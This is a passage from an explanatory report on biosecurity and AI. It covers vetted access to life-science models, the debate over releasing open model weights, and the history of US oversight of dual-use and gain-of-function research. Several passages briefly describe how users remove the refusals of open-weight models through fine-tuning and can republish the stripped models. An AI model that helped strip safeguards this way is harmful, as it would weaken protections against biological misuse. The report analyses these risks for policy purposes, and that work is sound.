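The companies do the checking themselves, and they mostly check organisations. OpenAI's special access programme admits select institutions that have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and how they intend to use the model. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with making a weapon and monitors for abuse.

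OpenAI has a dedicated life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. In May 2026 the company extended access to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence and public health, as described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. In October it added a plan for universities. *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* describes the plan as sponsored access for eligible laboratories, with one application for the whole laboratory.

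Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. Price is a separate obstacle, and Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announces 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for researchers.

No outside body requires the companies to do any of this. Gounder quotes Tom Inglesby, head of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who praised Anthropic in September 2026 for finding its five cases and making them public. He also pointed out that its efforts were voluntary and that no US government policy required developers to evaluate their models for biological risks. A company that vets applicants also sells to them, so it has a commercial reason to approve a large customer and little reason to spend a week investigating a small one.

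### Where verification gets difficult

When a state laboratory applies for access, the company can confirm that the laboratory exists, that it has good containment and that the applicant works there. These checks don't show what the research is for, and an applicant at Biopreparat might not have known. The company will probably approve the laboratories of friendly governments and reject those of hostile ones. That may be the best rule available, but it sorts applicants by foreign policy, and Koblentz's point about military institutes applies to friendly and hostile governments alike.

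An independent scientist, such as a retired virologist or the founder of a two-person start-up, may be entirely trustworthy but have no biosafety committee, account representative or university to vouch for them. OpenAI's institutional programmes have no obvious place for such a person. Rejecting them would mostly reflect how hard they are to check, not how dangerous they are. A developer could offer intermediate access, such as for a single project sponsored by a recognised institution, though somebody would have to pay for the extra vetting.

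Researchers in excluded countries cannot apply. Legitimate scientists and weapons scientists there both have to hide their location to use Claude, so hiding it does little to distinguish them, which weakens the evidence in the September cases. If legitimate scientists there could apply openly, anyone who still hid their location would look more suspicious. However, a government running a weapons programme could give its own staff excellent references, and the company would have few ways to check them. Keeping the exclusion is simpler and perhaps safer, but it leaves honest researchers to choose between worse tools and breaking the rules.

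Vetting users does not stop a thief from using an approved person's account. In one hacking case in Anthropic's September report, an intruder used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks. The risk grows with the number of people approved. The most users that Anthropic had allowed one life sciences company to exempt from its classifiers was 10,000. If each of those accounts had a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, there would be ten thefts a year on average. Each would give the thief answers that the developer had decided the public should not have.

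A developer that offers verified access therefore has to keep monitoring users after approving them. Anthropic argues that it needs information about accounts and institutions, and that it must retain some record of conversations to detect misuse. For a drug company or university laboratory, those conversations may contain its most valuable unpublished work, so the scientists with the strongest case for using a less restricted model also have the most to lose from the developer keeping those records.

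## The argument over releasing model weights openly

Verified access works only while the developer keeps the weights private. Once they are public, a vaccine laboratory, a retired virologist and a weapons programme can all use the same model, and nobody can take it back. People who agree about the evidence on safeguards still disagree about whether developers should release capable models openly, in large part because they disagree about what to compare a release with.

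### Marginal risk

Supporters of open release usually argue from marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

Their argument has four premises:

1. What matters is how much a release changes the risk, however alarming the model's answers look on their own.
2. Search engines, textbooks and existing models already give an attacker most of the help that the new model would give.
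3. Open release brings large benefits.
4. A release is acceptable if its benefits outweigh the risk it adds.

If all four hold, a developer may publish a model that answers dangerous questions, provided that attackers could get equally good answers elsewhere.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for checking the second premise. An analyst first names the attacker and the method, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst then gives the evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

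When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, six were incomplete. The studies had not shown that open models added to the risk, and nobody had shown that the added risk was small. Where there was good evidence, the added risk varied with the type of misuse. Open image models had made it much easier to create fake sexual images of real people, while the added risk from automated searches for software flaws seemed low. On biology, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the information open models could give about dangerous pathogens was already on the internet, and cited the 2024 studies by RAND and OpenAI. The second premise needs new evidence for each generation of models.

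The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a similar approach in July 2024. Its *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from hosted models, from other technologies such as search engines, and from weights already public. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to monitor the evidence and keep the option of restricting some models later.

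NTIA added two warnings that people who cite its conclusion often leave out. The first is that releasing an unsafe model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems already exist. The second is that most evidence about a model comes from people who study it after its release, so proof that a developer should have withheld the weights may come too late.

A hosted model that knows as much biology as an open one is an alternative for an attacker only if the attacker can get past its safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the most cautious of 52 models refused almost all of the dangerous biology prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Better safeguards on hosted models therefore raise the marginal risk of releasing an equally capable open model. An odd consequence of judging releases by marginal risk is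 that one company's poor safeguards make it easier for others to justify publishing weights.

### What openness is good for

Researchers could measure how quickly fine-tuning removes refusals only because they had models they could download and alter. Some research on how models work internally also needs the weights. Openness also helps other scientists repeat experiments, because a hosted model may disappear while a downloaded copy stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues add that some research needs more than the weights. Tracing the source of a model's biases, for example, requires the training data, which most developers keep private.

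Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's safety claims. Outsiders can test a hosted model only through the access the company gives them, and in a dispute like the one over Anthropic's logs they have to take the company's word.

Privacy matters a great deal in biology, and a drug company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep its unpublished work out of a developer's records. The model is also available to independent scientists with no institution to vouch for them and to honest researchers in countries that hosted services exclude.

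The economic case is less certain. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. A small firm avoids that expense by downloading them. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, cited lower costs when it urged US lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). But cheap models do not reduce a few companies' control over the supply of AI chips. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the effect of open weights on competition a key gap in the evidence.

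Supporters also object to a handful of companies deciding what everyone's AI will and won't do. The objection has some force in biology, where scientists in many countries depend on a few American firms to judge which virology questions are too dangerous. Security staff have run into the same problem. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used an open-weight model to investigate a breach after the guardrails on leading US models hindered the work. A biodefence laboratory could face a similar problem during an outbreak. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that indiscriminately suppressing models' biological capabilities would also remove their help with vaccines, diagnostics and disease surveillance.

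### What makes a mistake costly

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but a release cannot be undone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk. Waiting six months means losing six months of benefits, some of which may be large, but a developer that releases a dangerous model has no remedy. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models, so concern about irreversibility is not confined to companies that compete with open models.

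Because released weights cannot be recalled, a developer also has to assess what the model could do years later, after people have fine-tuned it further and connected it to better tools.

Nobody can monitor how people use an open-weight model on their own computers. Anthropic found its five biology cases by watching its own platform, and it would have missed them if those scientists had run an open-weight model privately. A lack of known misuse of open models is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare. Users can also remove an open-weight model's refusals, as TamperBench and other tests have shown.

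These facts are true of every open-weight model, including those too weak to help anyone do harm. They make a wrong decision more harmful, but to show that a particular release is wrong, critics still need evidence about what the model can do.

Running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier releases to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. This protection is limited because one such group can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else. It may also be short-lived, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year.

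### When each release adds only a little

Suppose that the chance of a catastrophic attack in a given year is 1 in 10,000, and that developers may release any model that raises the current chance by no more than a tenth. If every release uses the full allowance, the chance after *n* releases is

R(n) = R(0) × 1.1ⁿ

| Releases so far | Yearly chance, per 10,000 | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
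| 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 4.59 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 9.85 | 0.90 |

After 24 releases, or two years at one a month, the risk is nearly ten times what it was. Every developer followed the rule, and each could truthfully call its contribution small compared with what was already available. Even without compounding, if each release added a fixed 10% of the original risk, the total would rise to 3.4 times its starting level.

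The rule fails because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 compares this to a frog in slowly heating water, and concludes that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk. With a limit of 2 in 10,000, the first seven releases in the example would go ahead but the eighth would not, even though each raises the risk by a tenth.

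Defenders of open release have several good replies. One is that the increments often overlap. If an open model can already do something, a second model with the same ability adds almost nothing, so most releases would use none of the allowance. Only releases that advance what open models can do should count, and there are far fewer of those. The rise is therefore slower than in the table, but it continues because the best open models keep improving.

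Another reply is that holding back one model achieves little if a rival will publish a similar one next month. This may be true for each developer separately, but holding back would make a difference if all of them did it. That is a reason for a shared limit, though it also explains why a company acting alone may see no point in restricting its own releases.

The most important reply is that defences improve too. Kapoor and colleagues built this into their framework, and Tse and colleagues argue that the same model can pose an acceptable or unacceptable risk depending on how well prepared a society is when the model arrives. In the example, if better defences cut the risk by 5% after each release, the chance after 24 releases would be about 2.9 in 10,000 instead of 9.85. Keeping the chance level would take a cut of about 9% each time. Nobody has shown that biological defences are improving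 at close to the pace of new models.

The objection therefore shows that marginal risk should not be the only test, but it does not show that open releases should stop. Its weakness is that nobody can estimate the yearly chance of an attack well enough to enforce a limit on it. A limit on what the model can do is more practical, and OpenAI used one for gpt-oss alongside its comparison with existing open models.

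*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI developer, applied the marginal argument to its Inkling models in 2026. The company tested the models with their refusals trained away and found no new uplift on chemical, biological or cyber tasks compared with other open-weight models. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. The company accepts that such a finding is "important but not sufficient", so it also considered whether Inkling would make existing abilities easier to use. Its decision still rested mainly on a comparison with models that others had already released.

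### How far open models trail

Researchers usually express the gap between open and hosted models in months. They find the earliest hosted model that scored about as well as the best current open model, and count the time between the two release dates.

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models' hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The Institute considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests.

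| Source | Ability | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AI Security Institute | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January–May 2026 | about 4 months |

The Institute found that the gap in hacking was narrowing, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the general gap as widening slightly. They used different tests, so both could be right. The four-month estimate of the general gap is probably too low. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a science newsletter, notes that Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of repeated resamplings of the data. Companies also keep some of their best models unreleased. The Institute's figures may overstate the gap, because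 it did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models.

None of these figures is about biology, and the Institute warns against extending its result to other abilities. Nobody seems to have published an estimate, in months, of the lag in biological skills. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), in August 2025 gpt-oss and OpenAI's leading hosted model scored 1.2 percentage points apart on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and other open models did about as well as gpt-oss.

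That suggests a small gap at the time, but converting a difference in points into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising. The size of the gap also depends on the test, since gpt-oss compared less well with the hosted model on some of OpenAI's other biology tests. SecureBio now publishes an index of biological capability built the same way as Epoch AI's general index, so a proper estimate of the gap should be possible.

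The gap could also be different for biological design models, which developers have usually published openly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of companies that sell design services online while keeping the weights and data to themselves. If developers keep the best new models private in this way, open ones may fall further behind, though outsiders will know less about what the private ones can do.

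The lag helps determine the length of the "adaptation buffer", the time governments and companies have to strengthen their defences before an equally capable open model arrives. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. If the general lag of four months applied to biology, an open-weight equivalent would arrive around January 2027, and if the lag were a year, it would arrive around September 2027. These dates illustrate how short the buffer could be and are not forecasts.

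Whether such a period is useful depends on how long defences take to build. A software company can often fix a flaw and release an update within weeks. New vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and laws on who may buy dangerous materials usually take years. A period that gives security teams a reasonable chance may therefore be far too short for public health, unless preparations began long before the hosted model appeared.

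### Between full release and none

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps. Thinking Machines suggests beginning with a limited group who can query the model, then moving to monitored public access, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. An intermediate step is to let people fine-tune the model on the company's computers, which provides much of the benefit of open weights while letting the company watch for abuse and revoke access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has an interest in recommending one. It has also not yet settled the hard question of what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

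In August 2026, Z.ai judged its new GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Axios noted that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over the model once the weights were out. Two weeks is enough to run more tests and fix some urgent flaws, but in biology such a delay would achieve very little beyond the testing.

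Testing before release matters more for open models because a release cannot be undone. Tse and colleagues want developers to test what a well-resourced group could do with the weights after removing the safeguards, and to set a lower danger threshold than for a hosted model with the same abilities. They sort models into three zones: full release, restricted or staged release, and suspension. They also want developers to review periodically whether a series of acceptable releases has changed the standard the next one should meet. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise argues for concrete, testable criteria, and says that a developer should not release a model it cannot release safely.

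The US government has taken a different course. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a new voluntary framework for testing models before release would cover only leading closed models with advanced hacking abilities and would exempt open models made by US companies (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The government had still not published the framework in October, so its exact coverage remained unclear (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The exemption does limited harm while the most capable models are closed, but it is hard to justify on safety grounds because developers can't correct a mistake in an open model after releasing it.

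A developer could also publish a version that lacks the most dangerous knowledge and keep the complete model for approved scientists. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, supports this approach for highly dual-use abilities. Ordinary users would keep nearly all the benefits of openness, but virologists would have to apply for the rest. A filtered release adds less to the running total than an unfiltered one, though the tests of data filtering showed that it is not a permanent barrier.

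Staging, testing and filtering do nothing about models that are already public. The only remaining protections against misuse of those models are outside the model, such as checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, better detection of outbreaks and faster production of vaccines. Some legal controls may also still work after publication if governments apply them at the right points, as Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Outside defences also work whichever model an attacker used, or if the attacker used none.

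These defences are also slow and expensive, and most of the cost falls on governments and on companies that had no part in the release. A developer can publish weights in an afternoon without checking whether any of the defences are ready. Unless readiness becomes part of the decision to release, the time available to prepare will depend on when the next company chooses to publish.

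## How the life sciences govern dual-use research

Published research, like released model weights, cannot be recalled, and biologists faced this problem long before AI developers did. The United States, which funds much of the world's biomedical research, oversees dangerous work mostly by attaching conditions to its grants. Only a few rules, such as the controls on the most dangerous pathogens, apply to everyone regardless of funding.

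Officials built the system for governing dual-use research piecemeal, in response to scares. Some scares were about accidents and others about deliberate misuse, which call for different precautions.

### Asilomar and the fear of accidents

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. Some worried that an ordinary laboratory bacterium carrying the wrong genes might escape and make people ill. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to pause certain experiments until scientists better understood the hazards. The following February about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and journalists present, to decide whether the pause could end.

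They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated danger, and that a few experiments should wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines. Universities set up biosafety committees to apply them. An institution that takes NIH money for such work has to follow the guidelines in all its work of this kind, including projects that NIH doesn't fund. NIH relaxed many of the requirements as the years passed without a disaster.

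The guidelines are still in force, but NIH plans to replace them. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all biohazards and remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research. The public comment period closed on 19 October.

The Asilomar conference, often cited as proof that scientists can govern themselves, showed that they could do so on a narrow question. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda and chose containment as the remedy, which does not stop somebody from reading a paper and deliberately repeating the work.

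### The Fink report and the question of misuse

Preventing deliberate misuse became urgent in 2001, when someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, and most safeguards are designed to give such scientists access.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, asked a committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink how to reduce the risk that legitimate research would help an attacker. The committee's 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, better known as the Fink report, identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved closer scrutiny, including any that would make a pathogen spread more easily or a vaccine ineffective.

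The committee preferred a series of checks, run mainly by scientists, to government censorship of biology papers. Local biosafety committees would review the seven kinds of experiment before work began, journals would consider the risk of misuse before publishing, and a national board would advise on hard cases. The main change from Asilomar was that reviewers would ask what someone else might do with the results, as well as whether the laboratory was safe.

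In 2004 the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which had no power to forbid research. In 2007 the board proposed a definition of "dual-use research of concern" that shaped later US policy. The definition covers, roughly, research whose results, as far as anyone can reasonably anticipate, others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or security. Almost any biology could help a wrongdoer somehow, so the category stays small mainly because of the words "reasonably" and "directly".

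For several years the new checks were largely advisory. The United States had a definition of dual-use research of concern and a board, but no general rule requiring universities to look for such research before it began.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States and Japan submitted one to *Nature*. NIH had helped pay for both projects. By the time NSABB saw the manuscripts, the experiments were finished and some other scientists already knew about them.

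The danger was an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. In December 2011 the board recommended for the first time that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let a reader repeat the work. The board thought the harm from misuse could be catastrophic, and that scientists and health officials with a real need could get the details privately.

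Opponents of withholding the details replied that health authorities in the countries where the virus circulated might need them, and that nobody could check the work without seeing it. Many also doubted that details shared among hundreds of people would stay secret.

The compromise was hard to carry out because nobody had a system for deciding who should get the full papers or for making sure that recipients kept them private. American export law added to the difficulty, because it largely exempts openly published research but may not exempt research shared selectively. The board therefore had less of a middle option between publishing and suppressing the papers than it had hoped.

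In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of work, which lasted about a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February, attended mainly by flu specialists, favoured full publication after a delay. NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts and new information about the risks and benefits. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June. The Dutch government had meanwhile required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad, and he applied for one under protest.

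The experts had all read the same paper and still split 12 to 6, which suggests that there was no agreed test for what is too dangerous to publish. The dispute did not produce one, but it did convince officials that they should start assessing the risks before a project is finished. In the week of the board's second vote, the US government told its agencies to review research they funded on 15 listed agents and toxins if it involved any of seven kinds of experiment. A further policy in 2014 made universities responsible for identifying such projects and planning how to reduce the risk.

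### The pause of 2014 and what replaced it

In 2014 the worry shifted back to accidents. Dozens of staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency also sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Critics of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property, could now point out that even the best-known laboratories make mistakes, though these accidents did not come from such research.

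In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked scientists already doing such work to pause. The government then commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, and sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework that allowed it to fund work likely to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" if the proposal first passed a review. A panel of officials asked whether the benefits justified the risks, whether the laboratory could do the work safely, and whether a less dangerous experiment would answer the same question.

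The panel saw only a handful of projects in the framework's first years, and HHS did not publish the panel members' names. The funding agency decided which proposals to refer, so the panel never saw projects that agency staff judged to be outside the definition. The referral process became a national political issue after COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, where NIH had helped fund research on bat coronaviruses without sending it to the panel. Some people think the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, while others think the evidence points to infected animals.

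By 2024 the US government had two overlapping sets of rules, one for research that could be misused and one for research on pandemic pathogens. The first applied to a list of 15 agents, none of them a coronavirus. In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the two in a single policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The policy had a much longer list of agents for the first kind of research and required department-level review for the second.

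On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to replace the existing policy within 120 days, but they took more than 14 months. NIH acted on the order in the meantime, according to a notice summarised by the University of Maine. It ended support for dangerous gain-of-function projects run by foreign organisations in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspended the rest at least until the new policy was in place.

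### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The new rules, set out in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), divide risky research into four categories. The policy is dated 20 July and was released on 28 July.

| Category | What it covers | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society | Prohibited |
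| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Work that could lead to one of those outcomes and to serious harm | Possible after independent federal review |
| Research involving countries or entities of concern | Work in a listed country, or by a listed person or institution outside the United States | Prohibited |
| Other risky international research | Possibly threatening work in a country with inadequate oversight | Possible after a risk assessment |

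In outline, the seven outcomes are making a biological agent more harmful, weakening immunity or vaccines against it, helping it resist treatment or escape detection, making it hardier or easier to spread, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, making a population more susceptible to it, and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent. The first includes creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

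The ban covers a project only if it produces one of these outcomes and could cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that stops a health system from working properly. An information hazard can also count, so reviewers may have to consider what a paper would reveal even if the laboratory is safe.

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, highlights the move from a limited list of pathogens to a judgement about consequences. A list is easy to apply, but it leaves out any pathogen its writers did not think of. A judgement about consequences can cover a new virus as soon as someone discovers it, but it leaves scientists less sure whether the policy applies to their work.

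The line between the first two categories is particularly hard to draw. A project is prohibited if the risk of a listed outcome is "substantial", and reviewable if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Neither term has a numerical threshold. If experts put the chance at 5%, one reviewer could reasonably call that substantial and another merely non-trivial, so two scientists proposing equally risky projects could get different funding decisions.

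It is also unclear how much a project's benefits count under the new policy. Under the 2017 framework, reviewers could approve a dangerous project if its benefits were large enough. The new federal board is supposed to confirm that a project does *not* meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Under a footnote to that definition, however, reviewers should weigh the possible harm of some research against its contribution to medical countermeasures. Without the footnote, the requirement would seem to be a flat ban. With it, the policy could be much stricter than its predecessor or only somewhat stricter, depending on how much weight the footnote gets.

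### From attestation to audit

Before applying for a federal grant, the scientist in charge of a project must make the first decision about whether the proposed work is or might be dangerous gain-of-function research, and confirm the answer in writing. If it might be, the scientist and the institution prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits to go with the application.

The institution reviews projects through a body of at least five people with relevant expertise and no stake in the project. The institution's official contact must certify that every federal application is accurate. If an agency is seriously considering a project that might qualify, the scientist and the review body write a full risk assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of the prohibited category. The plan may involve changing the experiments, tightening physical and computer security, or telling a journal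 about the risks before submitting a paper.

The funding agency checks the paperwork and looks for risky projects that the scientist missed. It then sends the case to a single independent review board, which serves the whole federal government and aims to respond within 90 days. Urgent cases connected with national security or a declared emergency can have a 30-day limit. The board makes a recommendation, but the agency decides. Unlike the HHS panel, the board will have to name its members, and it will report publicly on its recommendations each year.

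If the project is funded, the institution reviews it at least once a year. A scientist who finds that the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

Most applicants will attest that their work raises no concern. The board may audit up to 25% of these negative attestations each year, picking them at random. If it used the full allowance, a scientist who filed one false attestation a year would face this chance of at least one audit within five years:

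1 − (1 − 0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.76

At an audit rate of 5%, the chance would be about 23%. The policy sets a maximum audit rate but no minimum, so the deterrent depends on staff and money that the policy does not guarantee. NIH alone makes thousands of awards a year, and properly auditing a quarter of them would be a lot of work for any board. An auditor must also notice what is wrong with a proposal that its author has described as harmless.

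Violators can lose their current federal funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and an institution can be penalised for one employee's violation. These penalties can also apply to people who honestly fail to recognise and report dangerous work that they did not anticipate. Grant agreements must state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times what a false claim cost it.

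### Private money and computers

The policy bars federal funding for the research but does not make it illegal, so a foundation or company can still fund an experiment that NIH cannot. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such work would require new legislation, and it has asked a group of agencies to explore the options.

A university that takes federal money must still check all its life sciences research against the definitions and report any privately funded projects that qualify to its main federal funder each year. An institution with no federal money is strongly encouraged, but not required, to set up similar checks, and is warned that ignoring them may count against it if it ever applies for federal funding. This puts considerable pressure on a university that depends on grants, but a well-financed private laboratory can ignore it.

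Research done purely on a computer, including work on software that designs new biological agents, is generally exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make or modify an agent that came out of such work. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, the administration chose to monitor the combination of AI and biology through an interagency group instead of prohibiting it. A team could therefore use federal money to train a biological design model without review by the federal board, although it would need review to make some of the agents the model designed.

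### What had taken effect by December 2026

The prohibition is official policy, but most of the system for applying it was not operating by mid-November. The government gave itself until 18 October to set up the federal review board and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, although an earlier passage of the same document allows agencies 180 days for guidance instead of 120. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to create their own review bodies and name their contacts.

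Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed the policy as awaiting guidance from agencies. There is no clear public sign that the guidance had been issued or the board set up by early December.

Until both exist, the 2025 suspension continues, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that every project the agency has flagged as potential dangerous gain-of-function research stays paused. Scientists on these projects currently face stricter rules than the policy was meant to impose, because their work may well be fundable after review but there is apparently nobody to review it.

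A report reprinted by the Chinese news site Huxiu in September put the number of paused projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. Scientists quoted in the report found this odd because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The paused projects also included antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen.

### The argument over the new policy

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy in the *Wall Street Journal* the day it was released. According to Nextgov, he argued that some research is too risky to pursue at all, that everyone in biomedical research has to watch for risks, and that scientists, institutions and funders should answer for how they do so. The first claim is the most contentious. The best argument for it is that a pandemic that began in a laboratory would mostly kill people who had no say in the experiment, and a vaccine that the research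 might one day have produced would not make up for their deaths.

Supporters can also point to a conflict of interest in the older arrangements, under which an agency could decide whether outsiders should examine a research programme it wanted to succeed. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the part of HHS responsible for health emergencies, promises in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that reviews will be "rigorously and impartially" conducted and will help restore public trust. A board serving every agency should be more independent than a panel inside one department, though the agencies will still set it up.

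The American Society for Microbiology, the main professional body in the field, objects that the categories are too broad. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, it said that shutting down the research they cover "will impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather fund safer facilities and better training than risk prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease.

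The government replies that the policy does not stop anyone from developing essential medical products or countermeasures. This answers part of the objection, since a company testing a finished vaccine should be fairly safe from the restrictions. But the vaccine may depend on years of basic research into how a virus evades immunity, and nobody could have labelled that research as vaccine development when it began.

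Segal's alternative also has a weakness, because the 2014 accidents happened at institutions with good facilities and trained staff. Better training makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule one out, and it doesn't affect what readers do with a published result. These are strong reasons to ban the few experiments that could start a pandemic. They are much weaker reasons to ban the many experiments that could not plausibly start one but might still fall under the seven headings. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how broadly officials apply the definition.

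Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls on risky pathogen research, warns in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". One agency might read "substantial risk" so narrowly that almost nothing counts, while another might stop routine work on common infections.

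Adding worked examples to the guidance could fix much of this. The White House must approve every agency's plan, which should keep NIH and the agriculture department from applying different standards. It also means that a few officials will largely decide how strict the policy is, and the next administration could make it stricter or looser without changing the text.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, goes further and thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" to do with infectious disease. ASPR denies any intention to impede scientists' ability to do or publish basic and applied research. Outsiders cannot settle what the drafters intended, but the policy can have a chilling effect either way. A borderline project means more paperwork, a wait of perhaps three months, and some chance of a five-year exclusion over an honest mistake,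 so many scientists will choose a safe project instead. The board's annual reports won't count the projects scientists never proposed, so the government could conclude that the policy was doing little harm.

The 40 paused projects give this worry some support, since few people would consider tuberculosis the most likely source of the next pandemic. But NIH flagged them under the 2025 order, before the new definitions existed. They show how broadly officials can flag research when they are in a hurry. The new board might allow most of them to resume.

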